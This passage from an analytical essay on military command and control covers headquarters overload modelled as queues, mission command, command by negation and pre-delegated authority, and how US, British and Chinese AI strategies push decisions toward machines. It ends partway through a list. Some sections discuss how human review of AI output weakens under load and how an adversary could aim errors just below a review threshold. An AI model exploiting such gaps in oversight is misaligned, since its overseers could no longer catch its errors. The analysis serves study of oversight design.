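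An obvious countermeasure is a component that moves work from busy headquarters to less busy ones. If a neighbouring brigade has only 40 outside orders, sharing the total equally gives each brigade 55, and both are safe. But if the neighbour already has 65, sharing gives each of them 67.5, just over the limit, and both collapse when only one would have otherwise. Redistribution therefore needs spare capacity somewhere, and whoever directs it has to know where that capacity is.

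The second condition also matters in a separate simulation, described in Boss and Gralla's *Robustness of decentralized decision-making architectures in command and control systems* (2022). They modelled a system that directs combat aircraft to targets and let one of three levels make the decisions. They ran it in 27 sets of circumstances, varying the number of targets and aircraft, the speed of messages, and how fast and far the aircraft could fly.

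Control from the top did very well in good conditions and much worse in difficult ones. It destroyed at least 90% of targets in about 55% of the circumstances. Control from the bottom was steadier but less effective, because local controllers often had to wait for aircraft or keep aircraft waiting for targets. In most intermediate conditions, the best results came from a mixture in which a higher level allocated the aircraft and a lower one directed them. The mixture lost some of its advantage when messages were slow, because the higher level was allocating aircraft on old information. The simulation did not vary how many mistakes the staff made, so it provides evidence about the drawbacks of redistribution but little evidence about collapse.

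### Keeping the load below the limit

The equations suggest other remedies. The most direct is to reduce *u* by sending fewer decisions upward, for instance through command by negation, under which a subordinate reports what he intends and acts unless someone forbids it. Another is to make mistakes easier to correct. Lowering *K* from 1.5 to 0.5 raises the limit from about 66 orders to 78 and turns an endless increase into one that levels off. Orders that include a fallback plan should help, since the subordinate can switch to it without asking, but Russian orders in 2022 rarely included one.

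A headquarters can also refuse to take on more than it can handle. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes this for institutions that review the output of AI systems. They would fix the amount of review time available in each period and carry over whatever does not fit. If *Q* is the backlog, *A* the newly admitted work and *C* the cap, all measured in hours of review, the next period's backlog is

*Q*(*t* + 1) = max(0, *Q*(*t*) + *A*(*t*) − *C*).

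The cap limits the reviewers' workload so that they have time to do each review properly. The backlog can still grow without limit unless less work comes in on average than the reviewers can do. The advantage of the scheme is that it makes overload visible, because somebody has to choose which cases to leave out and can be asked to defend the choice. When reviewers quietly rush instead, nobody decides which cases get poor attention. A brigade could adopt the same rule, though a battalion that gets no answer may ask again and add to the queue.

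### What automation changes

Software can raise the number of requests a headquarters can settle, but in the simple queue the average time from a request's arrival to its settlement depends only on the gap between capacity (μ) and arrivals (λ). Suppose a tool raises the brigade's capacity from 12 requests an hour to 15. If 11 still arrive each hour, the average time falls from an hour to fifteen minutes. If the tool also makes requests so easy to write that 14 arrive, the average returns to an hour.

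The gain in capacity may also be smaller than it looks. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, modelled office work in which a machine drafts an answer, a person checks it, and some errors slip through and return later as extra work. The machine relieves an overloaded queue only if

review time + chance of a missed error × time to repair it < time to do the job by hand.

This condition does not depend on how fast the machine writes. Enough of the work must also go through the machine. In one of their illustrations, handling a request through the machine takes 85% as much human time as handling it by hand. A brigade that receives 13 requests an hour but can settle only 12 by hand would have to send more than half of them through the machine to stop the queue from growing.

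Automation can lengthen the queue even when it reduces the average time spent on each request. In the same illustration, most machine drafts need only a quick check, but the occasional missed error takes a long time to repair and delays every request behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo find that the machine shortens the queue only once the staff would be busy about 76% of the time working by hand, or about nine requests an hour for a brigade that can settle 12. The tool therefore helps most in a headquarters that is already close to overload. At 6 requests an hour, it would lengthen the wait before anyone starts on a request from just under three minutes to three and a half. At 11, it would cut the wait from thirty minutes to seventeen. (These waits are shorter than the earlier table implies because manual tasks in the illustration vary less in length.)

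People are least likely to check an automated system's work when the office is busy. Every minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so a sensible reviewer looks only at the drafts that seem most likely to be wrong. When Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common in their model, the reviewer's best policy given the queue changed from checking every draft with at least an 11% chance of containing an error to checking only those with at least a 33% chance. The model assumes that errors are accidental, and Bartolucci and Vivo warn that an adversary who learns the threshold can aim just below it.

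Some designers build that behaviour into the software. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes a tool for people who defend computer networks. It estimates how much attention the operator has left and, as that falls, raises the threshold for showing him low-value cases. Signs of greater exposure lower the threshold, however busy he is. The tool handles and logs routine cases by itself. For others, it asks him to check a single risky step or audit the whole chain of reasoning. This would protect the operator from too many alerts, provided that the tool identifies low-value cases correctly. If it doesn't, its mistakes go unreviewed and may create more work later.

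In the model of self-reinforcing overload, a good tool would raise *a*, the load at which half the orders are wrong. Moving *a* from 100 to 120 while *K* stays at 1.5 raises the limit from about 66 outside orders per period to 84. A headquarters with 60 would then be much safer. But if better sensors and automatic drafting raise its traffic to 85, it will collapse, even though it has more capacity than when it was coping. Bartolucci and Vivo mention that their work could be extended to cover this kind of response, since AI that makes requests easier to submit may bring more marginal cases into the queue. They treat the number of arrivals as fixed, so they do not estimate the size of the effect. An army could measure it by counting requests before and after it introduces a tool, and by following each answer long enough to see whether it comes back.

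## Delegating authority to subordinates, and why superiors still intervene

A headquarters that wants fewer requests can let its subordinates decide more for themselves, which requires no software. The battalion at the river worked under command by permission, so it could act only after the brigade approved. The brigade could instead have given the battalion a purpose and left the method open, let it act unless someone stopped it, or specified beforehand the cases in which it could go ahead. Any of these would have got the company to the bridge before the enemy, but each would have given up some of the checking done during the wait.

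### Mission command

Kikuchi (2025), in *Mission Command in Networked Forces*, describes what the American version of mission command requires. The commander's intent must state the purpose and the limits within which subordinates may choose their method, and doctrine expects the commander to write it himself rather than leave it to his staff. Subordinates typically also need to know the intent of the commander two levels up, so that they can still choose sensibly when the situation changes or the radio fails. The US Army asks for "disciplined initiative", meaning initiative that serves the intent. All this requires the superior to trust his subordinate's judgement and the subordinate to trust that his superior will accept the decision afterwards.

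Suppose the brigade had told its battalions that the division must be across by nightfall, and had kept no decisions for itself. The battalion commander would decide at 10:05, eliminating all 25 minutes of waiting, and his company would reach the bridge at 10:25, 15 minutes before the enemy. Schaub (2017), in *Mission Command and the United States Navy*, identifies another gain: commanders at every level can decide at the same time. Requests from several battalions no longer queue at the brigade.

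When subordinates decide for themselves, their decisions no longer queue at the brigade, but the brigade no longer reviews them either. Nobody there will have looked for signs that the enemy has wired the bridge with explosives, or checked whether a neighbouring unit is about to shell the far bank. Kikuchi cites the historian Martin van Creveld on the general trade-off. A superior who takes decisions away from subordinates becomes more certain but makes them less so, while one who delegates must accept knowing less.

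It is unclear how often delegated initiative goes wrong. Walters (1995), in *Is Mission Control the Weakness of Maneuver Warfare?*, discusses a claim by another American major, Robert Leonhard, that it fails at least as often as it succeeds. Leonhard's only example, from the German campaign in Russia in 1941, did not persuade Walters. But Walters, who favours mission command, admits that its supporters had collected success stories and had not looked hard at failures. He guesses that most failures come from poor training and from units whose members change too often to learn each other's habits. Staffs can learn the basics of detailed control in a few classes and field exercises, which may be why they keep returning to it.

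Sources disagree about how well central control served the American attack on Iraq's army in 1991. Walters counts the attack as a success for detailed control, against an enemy who barely moved. The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command* blames rigid control for pushing the Iraqi Republican Guard out intact, able to fight again a few weeks later. Both can be right, since detailed control may win a battle and still be too slow for pursuing the enemy afterward.

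### Command by negation

Command by negation, in which a subordinate goes ahead unless his superior forbids it, developed at sea. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, dates the practice to between the Second World War and the 1950s. Radar produced more information than a captain could take in from the bridge, and aircraft and guided weapons sped up the fighting until no captain could stay available and informed around the clock. Captains began to let their warfare officers make decisions, usually about weapons, and stepped in only to change or stop them.

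The US Navy organises groups of ships on the same principle. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *CWC Revisited* (1986), a Navy captain devised the composite warfare commander concept in the late 1970s. Separate subordinates deal with threats from aircraft, ships and submarines. Under American joint doctrine, they are to act without delay and keep the overall commander informed. The concept already had critics in the 1980s, though *CWC Revisited* attributed most of the problems to faulty use in exercises.

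On land, the results depend on how fast the superior can object. Suppose the battalion commander takes three minutes to report that he intends to cross, and his company then sets off, reaching the bridge at 10:28. His message goes through the same queue and review as before. If the brigade's intelligence officers find signs of a trap, the order to stop also arrives at 10:28, as the first vehicle drives onto the bridge. With an empty queue, it would have arrived at 10:19, while the company was still on the road. Under command by negation, the subordinate no longer waits for the superior, but the superior's veto is still delayed, so an overloaded headquarters ends up approving everything by default.

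A warship largely avoids this problem because the captain is in the same room as his warfare officer or on the same radio circuit. The Australian article includes the captain's presence in its definition of the method. It also describes the method as suited to defence and routine procedures, in which a trained officer carries out the ship's preplanned responses. The captain never hands over the decision to fire strike weapons.

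Senior American officers have treated command by negation and mission command as two names for one idea. Schaub, an army major who wrote his paper at the Naval War College, objects that they are comparing only one feature, decentralised execution. The river example gives him some support, because mission command reduces the brigade commander's workload and command by negation hardly does. Under command by negation, he still has to follow every crossing closely enough to stop a bad one.

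### Authority granted in advance

Rules of engagement are orders on when, where and against whom military units may use force. They let a superior decide a whole class of cases before any of them comes up.

The U.S. Navy's *Fleet Warfare* (2021) gives an example from the Solomon Islands. In battles such as Tassafaronga, in 1942, destroyer captains had to ask the task force commander before they fired torpedoes. By the time he agreed, their aim was out of date. Captain Arleigh Burke later obtained authority for his squadron to attack as soon as its radar found the enemy. At the Battle of Cape St. George in November 1943, the squadron destroyed three Japanese ships and damaged another without losing any of its own. But other things had changed too. Burke had moved the destroyers to the front of the formation, ahead of the cruisers, whose early gunfire used to give the whole force away, and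 the crews had presumably become better at using radar.

At the river, the brigade's order might have allowed any battalion to cross an intact bridge if its drone found no enemy nearby and no sign of explosives. If that check takes four minutes, the company leaves at 10:09 and arrives at 10:29. The brigade still reviews the risk, but the night before, and every battalion then applies the same test, whereas under mission command battalions could use different ones.

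A rule that delegates authority fits only the cases its drafters had in mind. Romania's forces reportedly had permission to shoot down drones but still could not comfortably do so over a residential area. A government that grants such authority also accepts that its forces may fire before it hears of the incident, which is a serious risk when the target may belong to a state with which it is at peace.

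Navies therefore delegate authority task by task. On an Australian warship, a warfare officer might answer a radio challenge from a foreign ship with an authorised reply and tell the captain immediately afterwards. The captain specifies what the officer may decide alone when launching a helicopter or sailing near contested waters, and can widen or narrow those limits as the threat changes. The right to use force in self-defence applies whatever the captain has delegated.

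### Why superiors keep decisions for themselves

Most Western armed forces have adopted mission command as doctrine or say they aspire to it, but their senior officers still reserve many decisions for themselves. One reason is fear of escalation. When a foreign warship shadows a ship near contested waters, a clumsy response could cause a diplomatic quarrel. Ships in this situation send a great deal of data home so headquarters can decide how to react. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto* adds that since about the 1980s, headquarters has increasingly had a fuller picture than the ship. An intervention from shore may therefore rest on better information, even if it comes late.

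Superiors also intervene because they remain accountable for the decisions they delegate. A commander who may have to answer to an inquiry or a court for a strike has an obvious motive to ask to see it first. It is hard to tell how much this matters compared with other motives. The Strategy Bridge puts more emphasis on careers, arguing that the American personnel system promotes officers who avoid embarrassment and that their juniors learn to wait for orders and go by the book. If so, subordinates send up some requests that no superior has asked for.

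The case for central control is strongest when many units need the same few weapons. A battalion commander can decide to cross a river, but he cannot assign himself the division's only available aircraft, because another battalion may need them more. Kikuchi traces the American rule that one commander should control all airpower in a theatre partly to the Battle of Kasserine Pass in Tunisia in 1943. Each air unit there had answered to the ground commander it supported, and officers blamed the defeat in part on the resulting waste. Aircraft also depend on one another. A bomber flying from the United States to the Middle East needs a tanker on the way and a radar aircraft to direct it on arrival, so someone has to coordinate all three.

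That coordination takes time. According to The Strategy Bridge, the cycle for producing an air tasking order, the schedule that assigns aircraft to missions, took twenty-four hours in the Vietnam War and seventy-two to ninety-six hours in the Gulf War and over Kosovo. The longer cycle may have allowed better coordination, since in Vietnam several competing commanders had divided American airpower among themselves.

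Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, think that networks tempt superiors to interfere even when they don't need to. A commander who can see and talk to nearly all his units may start moving them like chess pieces instead of coaching them. In Afghanistan, they report, the theatre commander often had to approve targets for operations by squads and platoons. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the whole chain of command watched from afar as the US 1st Marine Division advanced, and the division kept its freedom only because its superiors chose not to intervene. In 1940, the superiors of Germany's 7th Panzer Division lacked the technology to control it in detail, so its freedom did not depend on their restraint.

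A well-known claim about the same invasion suggests that even a networked headquarters can fall behind. The US 3rd Infantry Division, also advancing on Baghdad, is said to have stayed twenty-four hours ahead of what its corps and Central Command knew, and of the orders they sent. The figure comes from an article in The Strategy Bridge, based on a December 2005 interview with Major General Buford Blount, who commanded the division. Blount was not a neutral witness, since he was recalling his own success more than two years later, and the article cites no message logs or other records. It is also unclear what the headquarters did not know. They may have seen the division's position on a screen and still taken a day to understand what it meant and issue suitable orders. That would reconcile the claim with Simonetti and Tripodi's account of the Marines, but it is only a guess.

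### Whether AI moves decisions up or down

Officers have predicted for more than thirty years that computers would end mission command. Leonhard's article "The Death of Mission Tactics" appeared in 1994. Artificial intelligence has revived the argument because the same software can serve a lieutenant or a general.

*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* argues for delegating authority to junior officers. In its opening scene, a soldier named Shevchenko receives a single alert from the DELTA combat system about an armoured column three kilometres away. He requests a strike, and it lands while analysts at headquarters are still working through the rest of the data. The software has filtered that data down to what he needs to act. But Shevchenko still has to request the strike, and the scene doesn't show who approved it. If someone at headquarters had to,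 the tool shortened recognition and reporting but left the rest of the process unchanged.

Simonetti and Tripodi expect automation to speed up observation, orientation and action but to concentrate the decision itself at the top, where leaders may feel that only they can respond to a very fast war. A leader might also come to treat the machine's recommendations as infallible and bypass the experienced staff who would have questioned them. This centralisation has a limit, because decisions pile up when one general makes them for hundreds of small units. He can keep up only by handing decisions back to subordinates or by approving whatever the software recommends, which would leave him deciding in name only.

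*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* finds it plausible that AI will encourage both delegation and intervention by superiors. Software that runs on a small unit's own equipment lets the unit interpret events and act without headquarters, while senior leaders who have a near-complete picture at headquarters are tempted to manage every action. The article quotes the French Army's observation that centralising digital tools can "slow down, paralyse, or discourage subordinate initiative". It expresses the hope that Western armies, with their tradition of delegation, will use AI to empower subordinates. The approvals in Afghanistan give reason to doubt this, since those armies had the same tradition then.

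An enemy may force superiors to delegate by cutting their communications, because even good software cannot help a headquarters direct units it cannot reach. Kikuchi explains that the US Navy and Air Force took up mission command after 2010 partly because they expected China, and to a lesser degree Russia, to attack their communications. But both services also want to concentrate fire from widely scattered ships and aircraft on one target, which favours more central control. JAPCC, NATO's air power centre, tries to meet both needs in *Centralised Command, Distributed Control, Disconnected Training?* by keeping priorities and resources under one commander but spreading planning and coordination over several headquarters, so that the others can continue if one is lost.

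### Australia's plan to separate command from control

The Australian Defence Force's *ADF Concept for Command and Control of the Future Force* (2019), which looks beyond 2035, proposes a more radical division of labour. Command would stay in a fixed hierarchy of people, but control could pass between "controllers", who might be staff officers, ships' warfare officers or machines. Commanders would decide what their forces must achieve, while controllers would decide how and would coordinate units without holding command over them.

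In its example of air and missile defence, a single operations centre normally allocates the tasks. If missiles threaten a group of ships, control shifts to a destroyer in the group, which has the best picture of the situation. If the enemy destroys the operations centre, the remaining units share control. The first unit on the scene generally takes charge until a better-placed one has caught up. Machines would take over where people are too slow, such as in jamming and counter-jamming. A human commander would set the machine's priorities, list what it may not do, and choose whether a person must approve its actions or may only interrupt them.

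The Australians considered letting command move around as well, but rejected the idea because it would blur who is in charge. They admit that under their own scheme, controllers may misread the commander's intent or lack the confidence to act on it, and units may disagree and have no central arbiter to overrule them. Everyone would need to trust the others a good deal, including the machines.

The proposal also relies on separating what a force must achieve from how it does so, and the two can be hard to separate, as in the river example. The battalion commander saw the empty bridge as a quicker way to get the division across by nightfall, and so as a question of how, but the brigade commander had made it a question of what by reserving the crossing for himself. Under the Australian scheme, somebody would still have to decide which of them was right, and the battalion might have to wait for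 the answer.

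## Where the pressure to automate comes from

Delegating authority to subordinates requires no purchases, yet armed forces that have long preached it are spending heavily on software and autonomous weapons. One reason is that some attacks unfold too fast for a person of any rank to respond. But much of the pressure comes from within the forces, which gather more data than their staffs can read and order their commanders to adopt AI, partly out of fear that a rival will do so first.

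### Inherent and induced time scarcity

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes two ways decision-makers can run short of time. Scarcity is inherent when the threat itself sets the limit. The paper's example is nuclear early warning, since a missile typically takes less than thirty minutes from launch to impact. Scarcity is induced when superiors press people to keep up with the speed of their machines. Here the paper's example is the reported Israeli practice in Gaza of judging targeting staff by their output.

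At the river, the forty-minute limit was inherent, because the enemy would be back at the bridge at 10:40 whatever rules the division set. Now suppose the division buys a program that drafts answers to requests, and then orders every brigade to answer all requests within five minutes. An officer who has to approve the move of a field kitchen now gets only five minutes, although the kitchen could wait until evening. If the division dropped its rule, the officer would have plenty of time.

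A superior who has induced a shortage of time can therefore end it by changing his own demand. Against an inherent one, a force can only act faster, prepare the decision beforehand or accept that it will sometimes be late. The main pressures on a brigade divide roughly like this:

| Pressure | How it reaches the brigade | Kind of scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| Fast or massed attacks | Missiles or drones arrive before anyone can approve a response | Inherent |
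| Jammed links | Units cannot ask for a decision, or the answer comes too late | Inherent |
| Smaller, dispersed staffs | Fewer officers share the same number of requests | Mixed |
| More sensor data | Reports arrive faster than the staff can read them | Mixed |
| Fear of a rival | Doctrine and exercises assume an enemy who decides by machine | Induced, until the rival does so |
| Orders to adopt AI | The brigade must use new tools and show results | Induced |

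The distinction between induced and inherent scarcity blurs over longer periods. If one state speeds up its forces only because it fears falling behind, any attack it made on its neighbour really would come faster, so induced scarcity in the first state can become inherent scarcity in the second.

### What the enemy imposes

The case for automation is clearest in massed attacks. An operator who needs fifteen seconds to approve each shot can approve eight in two minutes, which is not enough if twenty drones arrive in that time. Moving the authority from a general to a sergeant does not help, because the sergeant also needs fifteen seconds per shot.

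Jamming also creates a need to make decisions without radio contact. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that an enemy is likely to detect some older communication systems as soon as they are switched on, and that satellites will probably come under attack immediately. If the battalion at the river radios for permission, it could draw shellfire onto its own position. Its commander could rely on a program instead, but he could also rely on his own judgement or a rule the brigade gave him the night before.

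Recent coalition operations relied on large headquarters in fixed locations, which the ministry considers increasingly vulnerable to long-range missiles, swarms and cyberattack. It wants headquarters to be smaller and more mobile or dispersed, with many small elements that each perform fewer functions, so that the enemy gains less by destroying one.

Cutting staff does not reduce the work, however. If the brigade that receives 11 requests an hour gives up a quarter of its staff, and its capacity falls from 12 requests an hour to 9, its backlog grows by two requests every hour. Software is an obvious way to make up the difference. *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, a program for managing data and targets, to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003.

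That comparison of staff numbers does not establish how good the resulting targets were, or how much work better sensors and weapons had already saved since 2003. A headquarters that really cut its staff a hundredfold would be unable to go back to manual methods if the software failed. The UK Ministry of Defence wants to keep people at the centre of command and control partly so that they can carry on when technology is degraded or lost.

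### Data and automation momentum

The ministry also wants its forces to collect, process and distribute far more data, and to do it faster. It lists information overload among the problems that staffs will face, and proposes AI tools to help them make sense of the data. Each aim is reasonable, but together they could create a loop in which a tool that reads data makes it worthwhile to collect more, and the additional data creates a need for another tool. One name for this process is automation momentum.

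Suppose a brigade flies 40 drones for ten hours a day, producing 400 hours of video. Its six analysts can each watch eight hours, so together they see 48 hours, or 12% of the video. The brigade then gets a program that selects the 5% worth watching. That is only 20 hours, which leaves the analysts with time to spare, so buying more drones seems sensible. With 160 drones, the brigade has 1,600 hours of video and the program selects 80, which is more than the analysts can watch. The brigade now wants a second program to rank what the first one selects. It can hardly give up the first program, because without it the analysts would see only 3% of the video.

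Similarly, Amoroso and colleagues report that faster target generation in Gaza created a bottleneck among the people who had to approve the targets. But nobody seems to have measured the loop itself, by recording how much data a headquarters demanded before and after it got a tool. Drones and commercial satellite images would have become more plentiful anyway, so a rise in data does not prove that the tools caused it.

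A headquarters does not have to follow the loop either. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* describes field units sending a flood of data up the chain, largely out of habit, because no doctrine governs the flow. It recommends choosing more carefully what each decision-maker receives, and envisages specialised software for this. That software would be one more tool, but a commander could do part of the job without it by telling his battalions to stop sending reports that nobody reads.

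### Orders from the top

The United States has issued the most direct instructions. In an AI strategy signed on 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). One of the strategy's seven priority projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents (programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own) for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

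The strategy requires the department's chief digital and AI office to measure how quickly each priority project deploys its tools and how long its operational cycles take, and to report the figures to the deputy secretary every month. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* records that Hegseth gave the office thirty days to define the deployment measures. Later funding for tools will depend largely on measures of their use and their effect on missions. If use weighs heavily, funding decisions will create automation momentum, because staffs that rely on a tool will help its successor get funded.

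The pressure reaches field commanders through their exercises. The department's budget analysts will review any exercise or experiment that does not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems, and may adjust its funding. A commander who wants to practise working without software because he expects jamming would have to explain his choice to the analysts.

Hegseth's strategy treats fast software adoption and fast battlefield decisions as the same thing, though a department can achieve either without the other. The Department of War's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy* links them when it reports an order to keep "decision superiority on the battlefield" by matching the pace of private AI companies. The measure of operational cycles could extend the pressure for speed from adoption to battlefield decisions. Depending on how the office defines a cycle, the minutes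 an officer spends checking an AI agent's proposal may count as delay.

The strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but it estimates neither risk. Alignment usually means that an AI system does what people intend. The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and a monthly board may waive requirements that are not in statute. The latest commercial models are supposed to reach the forces within thirty days of public release, which leaves testers little time to find out where each one fails.

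Britain has made similar plans in milder language. *The Strategic Defence Review 2025*, from the Ministry of Defence, calls for drones, AI and autonomy to complement heavier conventional forces, and cites lessons from Ukraine. Its main project for faster decisions is the Digital Targeting Web. In the government's example, a sensor on a ship or in space identifies a threat, and an F-35, a drone or a cyber operation then disables it. The ministry will spend more than £1 billion on technology to speed up battlefield decisions, according to the BBC's *UK turns to AI and drones for new battlefield strategy*. *AI and Defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, gives 2026 as the target for a first working version of the web and 2027 for delivery.

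Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) explains the thinking behind the review. A recurring concept is "tempo dominance", the idea that the side that learns and adapts fastest wins. The article criticises British procurement for taking an average of six and a half years on projects worth more than £20 million. Cutting that to two years would make the forces more adaptable without reducing the time anyone has to decide whether to fire.

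The Elcano Royal Institute's *The UK Strategic Defence Review (SDR), cyber and British warfare* describes the British concepts as a rediscovery of the "Revolution in Military Affairs". This thesis, popular in the 1990s, held that sensors and networks would transform war.

In China, doctrine changed earlier. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) traces the change to the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a book from the National Defense University. That edition made "intelligentised warfare", in which AI and autonomous systems help a force make better decisions than its enemy, the dominant model of future conflict. A *People's Daily* article of January 2026, summarised by Chinascope, called for redesigning command and control to make it faster and more adaptable.

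Chinese military writers sometimes propose better training rather than automation as the response to faster operations. The army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, observed that the tempo of operations had risen and was straining units' ability to carry out orders. Jamestown Foundation's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* reports that the newspaper called for more realistic training so that staffs would grasp a commander's intent promptly.

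China's leaders may also want AI because they distrust their officers and hope decision-support systems will compensate for them. Lim (2026) discusses this suggestion, made by three American analysts, in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. Lim also discusses the purges that have left two members on the Central Military Commission, the seven-seat body at the top of the armed forces. One is Xi Jinping and the other has never commanded troops in the field. If the analysts are right, slower battles would not reduce the demand for automation.

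### Fear that a rival will delegate first

Lukas Filler thinks the perception of growing competition with China is driving American military automation. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, he describes a fear that hesitation will become a strategic liability, and a growing sense that survival depends on speed. He thinks forces will probably field systems before they understand the systems' limits as a result.

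In the *PLA Daily* article *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, two Chinese authors, Rong and Hu (2025), expect the same pressures from artificial general intelligence, or AI on a par with people. They think it would favour the attacker, making a first strike the best defence. They also expect each side to easily overestimate the other's systems, because nobody has practical experience of them. They see a dilemma in giving machines authority to fire, since a state that refuses loses much of the deterrent effect, while one that agrees lets machines make decisions about human lives. They conclude that people must stay in control, but do not explain how a state could ensure this without losing the deterrence.

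A small game shows how such fear can matter more than what the machines can do. Two states each choose whether to keep human approval for attacks or to delegate it. The payoffs to one of them are invented:

| | Rival keeps approval | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep approval | 3 | 0 |
| Delegate | 2 | 1 |

Both states are best off if both keep human approval, because neither has to live with machines that might start a war by mistake. But a state that keeps approval while its rival delegates does worst. If *p* is the probability it assigns to its rival delegating, keeping approval is worth 3(1 − *p*) and delegating is worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p*. Delegating is better when *p* is above one half. A state that raises its estimate from 40% to 60% will therefore switch to delegating, even though its machines have not improved.

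Capability still affects the decision. If unreliable machines reduce both payoffs for delegating by 0.5, the state switches only when *p* exceeds 75%. If they reduce them by 1 or more, it never has reason to switch. If each state preferred delegating alone to mutual restraint, reassurance would be useless, because each would delegate whatever it expected the other to do.

In the version above, reassurance could help, and China's army newspaper, *PLA Daily*, has offered some. Lim searched it for articles asserting that the human commander keeps final authority over AI-enabled operations, and found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. He presents this promise as increasingly frequent, but the number of articles connecting AI with command roughly tripled over the same years, so the promise became only slightly more common relative to coverage of the subject. His counts rely on keywords and, as he says,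 the newspaper shows what the institution authorises for print, so a foreign defence ministry could not safely infer from it how Chinese weapons work.

Militaries also watch their rivals. Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that in April 2026 *PLA Daily* pointed to the use of AI in the US-Israeli campaign against Iran and urged the Chinese army to speed up its own adoption of AI, which it called inevitable. It is hard to tell whether fear or capability prompted this, because the newspaper was reacting to something a rival had apparently done. A plausible reading of these writings is that fear drives delegation more than capability does, but none of the authors has measured the two against each other.

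### The argument from speed

Behind most of these policies lies an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. The side that decides faster gains the initiative.
2. People are the slowest step in the decision.
3. Machines can shorten that step without making the decision worse.
4. Forces therefore have to delegate decisions to machines.

The Modern War Institute's *Fighting for Seconds* predicts that wars which once took years may be decided in months or weeks, and that commanders who once had time to think will have to decide in seconds. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering* likewise expects differences in the capability and speed of decision-making to be decisive.

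A faster decision helps when an opening is about to close, as at the river. But the general claim that the faster side gains the initiative relies on a simplified version of Boyd's loop. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) criticises the quest for "rapid looping". In Boyd's fuller version, orientation draws on experience, culture and new information, and shapes what people notice as well as what they decide. Boyd also held that higher levels of an organisation have a slower rhythm, and that the faster rhythm of the lower levels must fit within it for the organisation to stay cohesive. If software had let the battalion cross at 10:15 but the division could not have sent anything after it until evening, the company might only have become isolated sooner.

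Johnson applies this to both great powers, finding that the Pentagon's plan for linking all its forces in one command network and a *PLA Daily* article on automating the loop both neglect the strategic consequences of tactical speed. His argument is conceptual, and part of it is out of date. In 2022 he described military AI as narrow algorithms trained on fixed data, while the Pentagon now wants the newest general models soon after their release. A newer model may have more recent data, but that does not give it knowledge of what a government is trying to achieve in a crisis.

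Whether people are the slowest step depends on the task. A person approving shots at incoming drones may well be the slowest step. At the river, the brigade commander's decision took only three of the twenty-five minutes of waiting. Even if a machine had made that decision and done the review instantly, the company would still have reached the bridge a minute late, because the request would have sat in the staff queue as before. Russian artillery in 2022 also lost time in a queue. Armies that blame human judgement for such delays may automate the one step that was adding some value.

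The claim about quality is the weakest. Amoroso and colleagues examine it for nuclear early warning, where supporters hope AI will give leaders more time to think by recognising a launch sooner. They respond that even a very accurate system can make rare mistakes, can fail in ways no human observer would, and often has opaque reasoning. Officers would therefore have to check its warnings. If AI recognises a launch four minutes sooner but checking takes six extra minutes, leaders have two minutes less to think.

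Skipping the check would be reckless because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that an attack has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on any given day, and that the system raises a false alarm one day in ten thousand. Only about 1% of its alarms would then be real. But officers also have to check the warnings of existing systems, so the relevant comparison is how much more checking AI would need. Amoroso and colleagues give no figure for this, so they conclude only that the checking may use up the gain.

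The quality of a system's output also depends on its input data. Lim argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear will exaggerate the readiness of their units, and that software which relies on their reports will reproduce the exaggeration. Systems that work mainly from sensor data are much less vulnerable to false reports. The tools meant to compensate for distrusted commanders are therefore the most vulnerable to this problem.

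In *Hands on the Trigger*, the American advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) accepts that autonomy has real value for processing data, for quick command decisions and where communications fail. Its broader objection is that AI is most fragile, and operators defer to it most readily, in these same conditions. It wants Congress to require a minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions. The objection is strong against anyone who tests a system in calm conditions and then cites the chaos of battle as the reason for using it. It would be much weaker if the system still worked in tests under jamming and deception.

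Forces do not have to delegate to machines, even if people are slow and machines are good. At the river, the company would have crossed in time without any software if the brigade had given permission the night before. Filler points out that the telegraph, the radio and the intercontinental missile each shortened decision times, and that commanders responded by relying on authority delegated in advance. He would allow them to do the same with machines, provided they set the limits carefully and understand how the system behaves within them. He adds that refusing AI can also be wrong, if a commander knowingly chooses a slower or less discriminating human process and more civilians die as a result. His argument supports delegation where a particular machine does better than the people available, but a commander cannot tell from a general order to move faster whether his is such a case.

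## Automated filtering of intelligence and targets

Armed forces collect far more sensor data than people can look at, so some now use software to filter it first. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, says that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Filtering software gathers the data, discards most of it and produces a shortlist for people to review.

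### From sensor feeds to a shortlist

The route from a sensor to a target has roughly six stages:

1. Drone cameras, satellites, radars and radio receivers send in their data.
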